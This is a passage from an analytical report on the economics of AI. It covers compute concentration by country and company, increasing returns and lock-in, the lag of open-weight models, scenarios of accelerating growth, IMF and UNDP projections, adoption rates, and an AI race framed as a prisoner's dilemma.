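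Economies of scale have the firmest basis of the three effects because they follow from the way costs arise. But they are limited because a language model uses compute for every answer, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to run for one more user. A company that doubles its users therefore needs many more chips to serve them, even though it can spread the cost of training across more users.

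Spending more on training does not guarantee a better model. Many leaders of AI companies believe in scaling laws, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as the idea that performance rises at predictable rates with model size, data and computing power. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4 scored 147 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150, although Grok 4 had used nearly eight times as much training compute. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. A company still seems to need a great deal of compute to reach the frontier, but its rank there also depends on other things.

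### From revenue to compute and talent

The link from revenue to compute is easier to observe. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company was set to double its quarterly spending on compute, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. It signed new contracts with Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave, and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had been using for its own models, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI presumably found the rent worth more than using the chips itself, so they went to a competitor with more customers.

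Compute also helps with recruitment, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. When Mark Zuckerberg tried to bring Meta back to the frontier in 2025, he offered top researchers enormous pay and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta did not depend on the loop for funding, because its money came from advertising and not from selling models. By April 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month earlier. A latecomer with a large income from another business can evidently catch up, though few companies have such an income.

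Investors can keep funding AI development before the revenue arrives. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes a loop that runs from finance to infrastructure, capability and productivity, with expected productivity attracting more finance. The framework is conceptual and contains no data. Herrera notes that the loop could break if a capable model does not make its users productive enough to justify the investment.

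### Network effects and learning by doing

Railway gauges are a standard example of a network effect. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the lines it connects with use the same one. Chatbots have little network effect, since a ChatGPT subscription does not become much more useful when a neighbour has one too.

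Anthropic's growth also suggests that network effects between users are weak. OpenAI had a head start and hundreds of millions of users, yet Anthropic, though smaller, more than tripled its revenue in three months. Much of the new demand was for coding tools, so Anthropic could have grown without taking OpenAI's existing customers. But if a large user base had been decisive, Anthropic would have found it much harder to win this demand.

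Network effects are stronger in chips. Programmers have long written AI software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's own set of tools. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. That preference probably reinforces itself, because when fewer developers use the Chinese tools, fewer people find the bugs and write the missing documentation.

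Users' questions and corrections reveal where a model fails, so a company with more users may improve its model faster, a form of learning by doing. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with this "data flywheel" and varies its intensity from 0.5 to 2.5. At some threshold in that range, competition among a few firms tips into monopoly. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions and does not measure the flywheel at any real company.

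According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, frontier developers are starting to use their own models to speed up work on the next ones. A company with better models would then do research faster than its rivals, even without extra customers. This might become the strongest link in the loop, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much time it saves.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

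The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, worked out what happens when technologies improve as more people adopt them. In his model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between two products, A and B. Half of them have a taste for A and half for B, and they arrive in random order. The value of a product to a customer has two parts:

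value = customer's own taste for the product + r × number of earlier adopters

Here r is the benefit each earlier adopter brings. Suppose customers rate their favourite product at 10 and the other at 8, and r is 0.1. Someone whose favourite is B keeps choosing it until A's lead outweighs the difference in taste, which takes more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 customers. Once A is 21 customers ahead, everyone chooses it, so its lead keeps growing.

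Until then, A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. One side is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, after an average of 21² = 441 arrivals. Because the products are equally good and the customers' tastes are evenly divided, A and B are equally likely to win, and the winner depends only on which customers happened to come early.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) had already listed four properties of such markets, including these three. Even someone who knows supply and demand perfectly cannot predict the final market shares. Small historical events do not average out. The result is inflexible, because a subsidy has to overcome the leader's whole accumulated advantage. In the example above, once A is 100 customers ahead, a government would have to offer someone who prefers B a benefit worth more than 8 to get them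 to choose B. When the lead reaches 1,000, the benefit would have to be worth more than 98.

The outcome can also be inefficient even if everyone chooses rationally. Suppose now that all customers have the same taste. A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first customer picks A, and so does everyone after. If they had all picked B, it would have been worth as much after 30 customers as A was after 30, and more from then on, but no single customer had a reason to go first.

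Expectations can make lock-in more likely. If ministries believe that a supplier will still be at the frontier in ten years, they have a reason to choose it today, and their contracts help make that belief true. Sellers have known about the theory of lock-in for decades. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, on the company's programming language: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." A company may therefore try to become the dominant supplier even when none of the customers wants there to be one.

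A simpler calculation shows how strong the returns have to be for a market to concentrate. Two companies start with 60 and 40 per cent of a market, and everyone buys again in each round. If buyers choose in proportion to current shares, the split stays at 60:40. If they choose in proportion to the squares of the shares, the leader's share rises to 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 per cent, in the next round. If they choose in proportion to the square roots, popularity counts for less and the gap narrows with each round.

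| Buyers choose in proportion to | Leader's share at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots of the shares | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| The shares themselves | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Squares of the shares | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

No buyer wants a monopoly in any of the three cases. Yet when each firm's next share is proportional to the square of its current share, even a leader that starts at 51 per cent passes 90 per cent in the sixth round. Whether AI production concentrates therefore depends on whether an advantage in size brings a more than proportional advantage in the next round. Economies of scale make this more likely, but users can easily switch between chatbots, which makes it less likely. The outcome can't be determined from the theory alone.

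### Compute by country and by company

The United States has roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 5 to 15 per cent, according to published estimates. The estimates below all derive from Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent. They differ mainly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known computing clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
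| AI chips that ended up in each country | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips owned by companies, by computing power | end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| The same ownership data, by electric power | latest available | not given | about 11% |

Epoch AI's cluster figures, which the Council on Foreign Relations repeats, are the most widely quoted. They match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which are based on a dataset of 500 systems. They include only clusters that researchers could find. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, cautioned that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

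Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newer estimate, from October 2026, which tracks chips through customs records and adds those made in China. It is the better guide to where compute is because it does not depend on identifying individual data centres.

Ownership of compute differs from its location, since American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute to Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips and any computing they rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, which would raise the Chinese share to 8 or 9 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures electric power instead and gets a higher share from the same database, about 11 per cent, probably because the chips in China do less computing per watt.

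Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which analysts call hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. Chip supply is more concentrated still. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of all AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and nearly all the leading designs depend on a single Taiwanese manufacturer.

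Most of the companies that build the best models own few chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies, which Epoch counts as the owners. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

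The developers' share of the world's compute may grow quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the two years to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent between them and keep growing a third faster than the total. They reach 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, since a couple of years of data cannot support a firm trend. Such growth would also have to slow eventually, because companies that already use nearly all of the world's compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips.

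Rising shares fit the theory of increasing returns but do not prove it, since American export controls also hold down China's share. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may simply be winning customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete for cloud customers, and a foreign ministry can use that competition to get better terms. But all three are American, so AI can be much more concentrated by country than by company.

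### The cost of staying in the race

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of American GDP. The hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter this spending would exceed the cash from their operations. After that, a company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings to keep building at the same pace.

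The cost of a leading AI data centre has risen accordingly. In March 2025 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware. The data centre that Amazon has since built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has capital costs of about $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips.

Those behind in AI may also pay more for each unit of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is roughly $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle. Both figures are estimates for single sites, so the comparison is rough. Increasing returns would produce a gap in this direction, but so would the export controls.

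Revenue is just as uneven. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If revenue pays for the next generation of models, Chinese developers need state support or income from other businesses to keep up.

Growth in compute has slowed. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. If the leading developers came to use most of the world's compute and still wanted to quadruple their own each year, total capital spending would have to more than double annually. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

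### How capability spreads

A frontier model loses its scarcity value quickly. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. A capability that only a few large customers can afford one year may be cheap enough for a school the next. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released a year or less earlier.

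Better methods explain part of this. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2025, was trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute but scores 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Stanford HAI reports that more careful selection of training data let OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieve results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

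Developers also imitate one another. Ideas spread when researchers publish papers and change employers, and developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. Rhodium Group lists distillation, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad among the ways Chinese developers get round their shortage of compute. It adds that new American restrictions could close off all three.

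Open-weight models let anyone with suitable hardware benefit from these advances. To measure how far they lag, Epoch calculates how much earlier closed models reached the best open-weight model's score on its index. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 152. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier. Since January 2026, the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly.

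The lag of open models differs from the average in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. The private tests can overstate it, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair estimate.

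The spread of capability weakens the loop by reducing the revenue that users bring in. Rhodium reports that even American companies now send routine work to cheap open-weight models and reserve frontier models for the most complex tasks. A leading developer can therefore charge a high price for its newest model for only a few months, which limits what it earns from each model and forces it to spend heavily on the next. As a result, smaller developers can follow the frontier more easily, but they probably have more trouble paying to reach it.

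### Why a short lag can coexist with a wide gap in compute

China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, yet its best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. One reason is that catching up to an existing model takes far less compute than developing the first one at that level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored about two points below it, with roughly an eleventh of the training compute. Its developers already knew that such a model was possible, had a good idea of which methods worked, and could skip many of the failed experiments that the leaders had run.

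A follower's lag can be calculated from the gap in compute. If a follower has 1/k of the leader's training compute, and the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of e each year, the follower matches the leader's present model after log k ÷ log e years. With k = 10 and e = 10, the lag is one year. With e = 1,000, it is four months. A fall that steep would be hard to achieve through better methods alone, which is why imitation matters so much. If both sides quadruple their compute every year, the absolute gap grows, but the lag stays the same because the ratio between them does not change.

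A training run is also small compared with a country's stock of chips. A data centre with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, such as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about two days and Grok 4's in six months, on the same assumptions as in the estimate for Grok 4. Huawei's chips perform less well in practice than on paper, but even a site several times slower could repeat Kimi K2.5's training within weeks. China therefore has enough compute to train good models, but too little for the experiments that precede a new model and for serving users afterwards. Chinese developers repeatedly name access to compute as their main constraint.

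Benchmark scores don't measure this capacity to serve. If American and Chinese companies had the same model and used all their compute to run it, the Americans could run about seven times as many copies. The difference matters more as people move from asking questions to using AI agents, programs that may work on a task for hours. Demand is already growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

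How much a lag of a few months matters also depends on the use. A tax office that uses AI to explain its forms loses little if its model is a few months old. A team that defends a power grid may lose a great deal if attackers have a model that can find flaws its own model can't. A lag could matter most in AI research, if better models speed up the development of their successors.

A government that runs open-weight models on its own servers, as Ukraine's digital ministry advises, will be some months behind the frontier and will still need compute. A few chips can serve a few thousand officials, but serving a whole economy takes vastly more, and Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's compute in 2031 at about 5 per cent.

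## How a lead in AI could widen economic gaps between countries

The size of a country's economy depends on how many people work in it and how much each of them produces. AI that could do most human work would make output depend less on population, because a country could add to its workforce by building chips and robots. The first countries to do so might pull far ahead of the others, even if none of them wanted to. The size of the gap would depend on whether AI keeps speeding up growth or gives it a one-time boost, and on how quickly other countries can copy the leader.

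### Growth without more workers

Until now machines have needed people, so each machine added without more workers has raised output by less than the one before. About a quarter of all income goes to capital, so in the standard economic model, doubling a country's machines without adding workers raises its output by about 19 per cent (2^¼ ≈ 1.19).

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would change if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour. Robots could then mine materials, build factories and power plants, and make more robots and the chips that control them. Because the machines would supply the labour, doubling them would also double the workforce. In one example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three quarters of their capacity doing so. The stock of factories then grows 1.75-fold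 every two years and doubles about every two and a half years, whereas national economies have recently taken about thirty years to double.

Growth of this kind would be fast but steady. It would accelerate if a larger economy also became more efficient, for example because more AI systems made more discoveries. Each doubling would then come sooner than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to happen. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's share of research rivals the human share, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate. However, they infer the growth of AI's cognitive work from trends in compute and efficiency, and a thousandfold increase in computation need not bring a thousandfold increase in useful research. They also describe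 general-purpose robots in 2025 as very clumsy.

If output came to depend on compute, energy and capital, a large population would give a country less weight in world politics. The United States has about seven times China's compute and would seem to gain most, but China is ahead in robotics and has more spare electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that authoritarian governments might expand their industry faster, because they can reinvest more of what they produce and ignore environmental rules. The country with the best models might therefore lose ground once growth depended on building things.

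### How a constant lead becomes a growing gap

Suppose that two economies follow exactly the same path, but one is a fixed time c ahead. If the follower's output at time t is E(t), the leader's is E(t + c). With ordinary exponential growth, E(t) = e^t, and the ratio between them is

e^(t + c) ÷ e^t = e^c

Time cancels out, so the leader stays ahead by the same proportion for ever. Now let growth accelerate, with E(t) = e^(t²). The growth rate is then 2t, which rises steadily, and the ratio becomes

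e^((t + c)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(t² + 2ct + c² − t²) = e^(2ct + c²)

This time t remains in the exponent, so the ratio grows without limit. With c = 1, the figures are:

| Time t | Follower's output | Leader's output | Ratio with accelerating growth | Ratio with ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 8.9 million | 1,097 | 2.7 |

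The follower always reaches the leader's old level one unit of time later, so the time lag between them never grows. But the gap in their wealth widens, even though the follower gets richer at every step and the leader takes nothing from anyone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer this as a toy example, and nobody expects real output to follow e^(t²). But on other curves too, the ratio between the two economies depends on how much the leader grows over the length of the lag. With a lag of six months, the leader is only 1.5 per cent larger if both economies grow by 3 per cent a year, 41 per cent larger if they double every year, and 64 times as large if they double every month. The six-month American lead that Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt estimated was in chatbots and software, and a whole economy could lag by much more or much less than its best models.

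The result depends on four assumptions: growth keeps accelerating, the follower cannot copy the leader's technology, resources do not run out, and nobody redistributes the gains. If growth settles at a steady rate, the ratio between the two economies stops rising but does not fall. If both economies eventually reach the same physical limit, the gap closes when the follower gets there, a little after the leader. That limit may be distant. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times the energy people use today.

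Copying shortens the follower's lag, but it has to keep getting faster to stop the ratio from growing. To hold the ratio at 20 in the example above, the follower would have to cut its lag from 1 at t = 1 to about 0.15 at t = 10. Redistribution could narrow the gap in incomes even if production stayed concentrated, but governments redistribute a great deal at home and very little abroad. If wages shrank as a share of income, a larger share would go to the owners of machines, and in poorer countries many of those owners might be foreigners.

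### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, a rate that would double the world economy in about 2.6 years. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant pace for 150 years, but growth in total world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, so there is a precedent for acceleration.

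Four years later he asked what such growth would do to the balance between countries, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative, and most economists do not expect even human-level AI to speed growth up much. His starting point is an equation in which each economy's growth rate is proportional to its own size:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

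Here Y₀ is the economy's initial output and k is a constant. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, produces 40. When the leader's output has doubled, the ratio of its output to the bloc's has risen from 1.5 to 2. After the next three doublings, the ratio is 3, then 5, then 9. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and after eight the leader produces more than 99 per cent of world output. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it could describe growth only for a limited period.

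Trade is the reason for treating the rest of the world as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of world output. The United States could also pull away together with its allies, since their combined output is already more than half of the world's.

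Davidson thinks dependence on trade would hinder a country with a lead in AI less than it seems. No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would have to relearn how to make chip-making machines if it stopped trading with the Netherlands. But even if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, each would keep the same share of the world economy, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. The leader could also negotiate terms that kept it ahead by threatening to stop trading.

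He takes the copying of technology more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods invented elsewhere. Advanced AI would probably spread the same way, because its value depends on factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to make robots with existing German machines. The robots would then be in Germany, and if several American companies competed for this work, German firms might keep most of the gains.

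To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, or the United States and its allies doing it to authoritarian countries by extending their controls on chip exports. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that secrets would leak far less once AI systems did the research, because no human would know them. On that view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone. The reply does not address the robot in the German factory, which a competitor can buy and take apart.

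If Davidson is right, competition between American companies would tend to spread the technology, so one country would come to produce nearly everything only if someone aimed for that outcome or at least tried to hold other countries back. A government might restrict exports purely for security, foreseeing the economic effect but not seeking it. A country could gain a moderately larger share of world output without any such policy.

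A temporary lead could also become permanent. If a country with a large lead claimed most of the solar energy available in space, others could later match its technology but not its resources. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources. He thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

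### Ten-year estimates from the IMF and the UNDP

Economists at the International Monetary Fund expect a much smaller change. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, treat AI as a boost to productivity that arrives over ten years. They estimate the boost for the United States and scale it for other regions:

regional boost = US boost × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the US) × access

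Exposure is the share of jobs in which AI could do or assist much of the work. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77, China 0.64 and low-income countries about 0.35. Access is 1 if a region can get the technology freely. In the sector that includes schools, hospitals and construction, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. If both have free access, the boost to this sector in low-income countries is therefore (0.47 × 0.35) ÷ (0.67 × 0.77), or about a third, of the American boost.

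Cerutti and colleagues then put these boosts into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework and got 6.8 per cent. Cerutti and colleagues therefore ran a high case and a low case, with American productivity gains of 4.3 and 1.5 per cent.

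| Region | Extra output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

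The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but even in the high case, the ratio of American to low-income output rises by only 2.6 per cent in ten years (1.054 ÷ 1.027), and the ratio of American to Chinese output by 1.8 per cent. A country growing one percentage point a year faster than the United States would make up the 1.8 per cent difference in about two years.

Restricted access to AI widens the gap. When Cerutti and colleagues assume that low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have half as much access, those countries' output gains shrink by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation helps, but large differences would remain even if each emerging or low-income country matched the best-prepared country in its group.

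The model behind these estimates leaves out the feedback that the argument about accelerating growth depends on, so the estimates don't refute that argument. In the model's high case, AI adds about as much to productivity growth each year as information technology did in the United States between 1995 and 2006. The model also omits foreign ownership, so it cannot show profits flowing from users abroad to shareholders in American AI companies. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that, because they measure exposure by people's jobs, they may underestimate what China's factories would gain from better robots.

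The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gave a stronger warning in December 2025. *The Next Great Divergence*, by its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific (Schellekens, 2025), argues that AI could reverse the long trend of many poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Across its effects on people, the economy and government, the paper describes richer countries as better able to use AI and poorer countries as less able to absorb the harm. For example, a rich country can pay to retrain call-centre staff, while Vietnam and the Philippines could lose such jobs without the money to cushion the loss. Governments with weak regulators may also come to depend on foreign systems that they cannot audit.

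Schellekens's evidence for unequal readiness relies partly on the IMF's preparedness index, so it does not independently confirm the IMF's result. According to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, and nearly $1 trillion to the output of Southeast Asian economies over a decade. Two points a year would make the region's economy about a fifth larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, a gain several times the IMF's high case for China or emerging Asia. The UNDP figure describes what AI could do once countries use it on a large scale, so it is closer to a ceiling than to a forecast.

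### Adoption by country

Microsoft publishes the broadest international comparison of AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period, using anonymised data from its own platforms and adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the world figure at 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The table compares that quarter with the second half of 2025, using regional shares from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

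| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rise in percentage points | Proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 1.5 | 9% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 2.8 | 11% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 1.3 | 9% |

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes AI adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. That is correct in percentage points, but relative to their starting levels, the North grew only slightly faster, and the ratio of Northern to Southern adoption rose from 1.75 to 1.79. The gap is wide, but two periods are too few to establish that it will keep widening. Growth in the leading countries must also eventually slow, because the share of people who use AI can't exceed 100 per cent.

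AI use in some countries differs widely from these averages. According to Digital Today, 12 of the 15 fastest-growing markets are in Asia, partly because models have become better at Asian languages. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* puts usage at close to 5 per cent in many low-income countries. It also reports that nearly 70 per cent of the world's 1.2 billion users are in developing countries, which is possible because most of the world's people live there.

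How widely a country uses generative AI bears little relation to whether it builds the models. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the United Arab Emirates ranks first, with an estimated 70.1 per cent. The United States ranks twenty-first with 31.3 per cent, almost level with Poland, which has no frontier model of its own, at 31.0 per cent. The comparison that matters most for world politics, between the United States and China, is harder to make because the Microsoft data behind the estimates has limited coverage in parts of China, as well as in Russia and Iran.

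Microsoft counts someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. This matters because differences in how intensively countries use technologies have probably done more to separate rich countries from poor ones than differences in when those technologies arrived. Schellekens draws on a 2018 study by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, which found that new technologies have reached poor countries with shrinking delays over the past two centuries, while the gap in how intensively people use them has widened.

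### Ding's case for diffusion

Intensive use is also central to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's explanation of why great powers rise. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is useful in almost every industry, but businesses take decades to reorganise around it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains a broad and lasting productivity advantage, even if others invented it. He rejects the common view that a country gets ahead by inventing the most important new products and dominating the industries that make them.

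Ding supports this with three historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics who could adapt machinery to different trades. In the Second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and overtook Britain. In the late twentieth century, many Americans feared that Japan's success in consumer electronics and memory chips would make it the leading economy. Japan was slower to spread computing to the rest of its economy and never overtook the United States. Ding attributes the differences mainly to education, particularly whether a country trained many ordinary engineers as well as a scientific elite.

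For AI, this suggests that training thousands of people to integrate AI models into hospitals and factories may matter more than a few months' lead at the frontier. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so his theory does not predict American decline. The three cases also have other possible explanations. Germany and Japan had smaller populations and fewer natural resources than the United States, and Germany lost two world wars.

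The history may also be a poor guide if AI does the adapting itself. A factory in 1900 had to wait for people who understood electric motors, but a capable enough AI system might redesign a factory and train its staff. AI could then spread in years instead of decades, and an advantage in compute would matter more than better engineering schools. Laws, budgets and people's reluctance to change how they work would still slow it down.

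The adoption figures fit Ding's theory in one respect: the country that leads in frontier models does not have the highest adoption rate. The figures don't show that Emiratis or Poles use AI more productively than Americans. Ding's argument also concerns productivity, which is separate from dependence. A country that used American models throughout its economy could catch up with the United States in income while becoming more dependent on American suppliers, so AI hegemony could grow even as the economic gap narrowed.

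### Signs of acceleration so far

Software development is probably the best place to look for early signs that AI is replacing labour, because coding tools improved quickly and programmers were among the first to use them. According to Microsoft, git pushes, which upload developers' code changes, rose by 78 per cent worldwide in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The number of software developers employed in the United States also rose, by 8.5 per cent in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier.

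If cheaper software leads customers to order much more of it, the number of programmers can rise even as AI does a growing share of the work. So far, AI seems to be making programmers more productive without removing the need for them, and human labour remains a bottleneck. The number of uploads is a poor measure of output, since a developer can upload many small changes without producing anything customers want. Microsoft, which sells one of the coding tools, says it is too early to know the full effect on jobs.

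The wider economy shows no sign of self-sustaining acceleration. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Even the supply of AI chips has grown more slowly since 2023. Developers who use their own models in AI research could still improve those models for some time before national output was affected.

None of this disproves the argument for explosive growth, which concerns AI and robots that can replace almost all human labour. Such systems don't yet exist, and accelerating growth looks much like steady growth at first. Better evidence would be an industry whose output kept growing faster while it employed fewer people, especially one that makes chips, robots or power plants, because its products would contribute to further growth.

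## Competition that no single country or company can leave

Nobody knows whether AI will accelerate economic growth, but a government that fears a rival might pull far ahead can see spending more on AI as a precaution. The rival's officials reason the same way, and each side's spending gives the other more reason to spend. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why both may continue even if both would rather stop.

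### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is what the first country gets and the second is what the second country gets.

| | Second country holds back | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First country races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second country holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second country races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is the better choice either way, and the same is true for the second country. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

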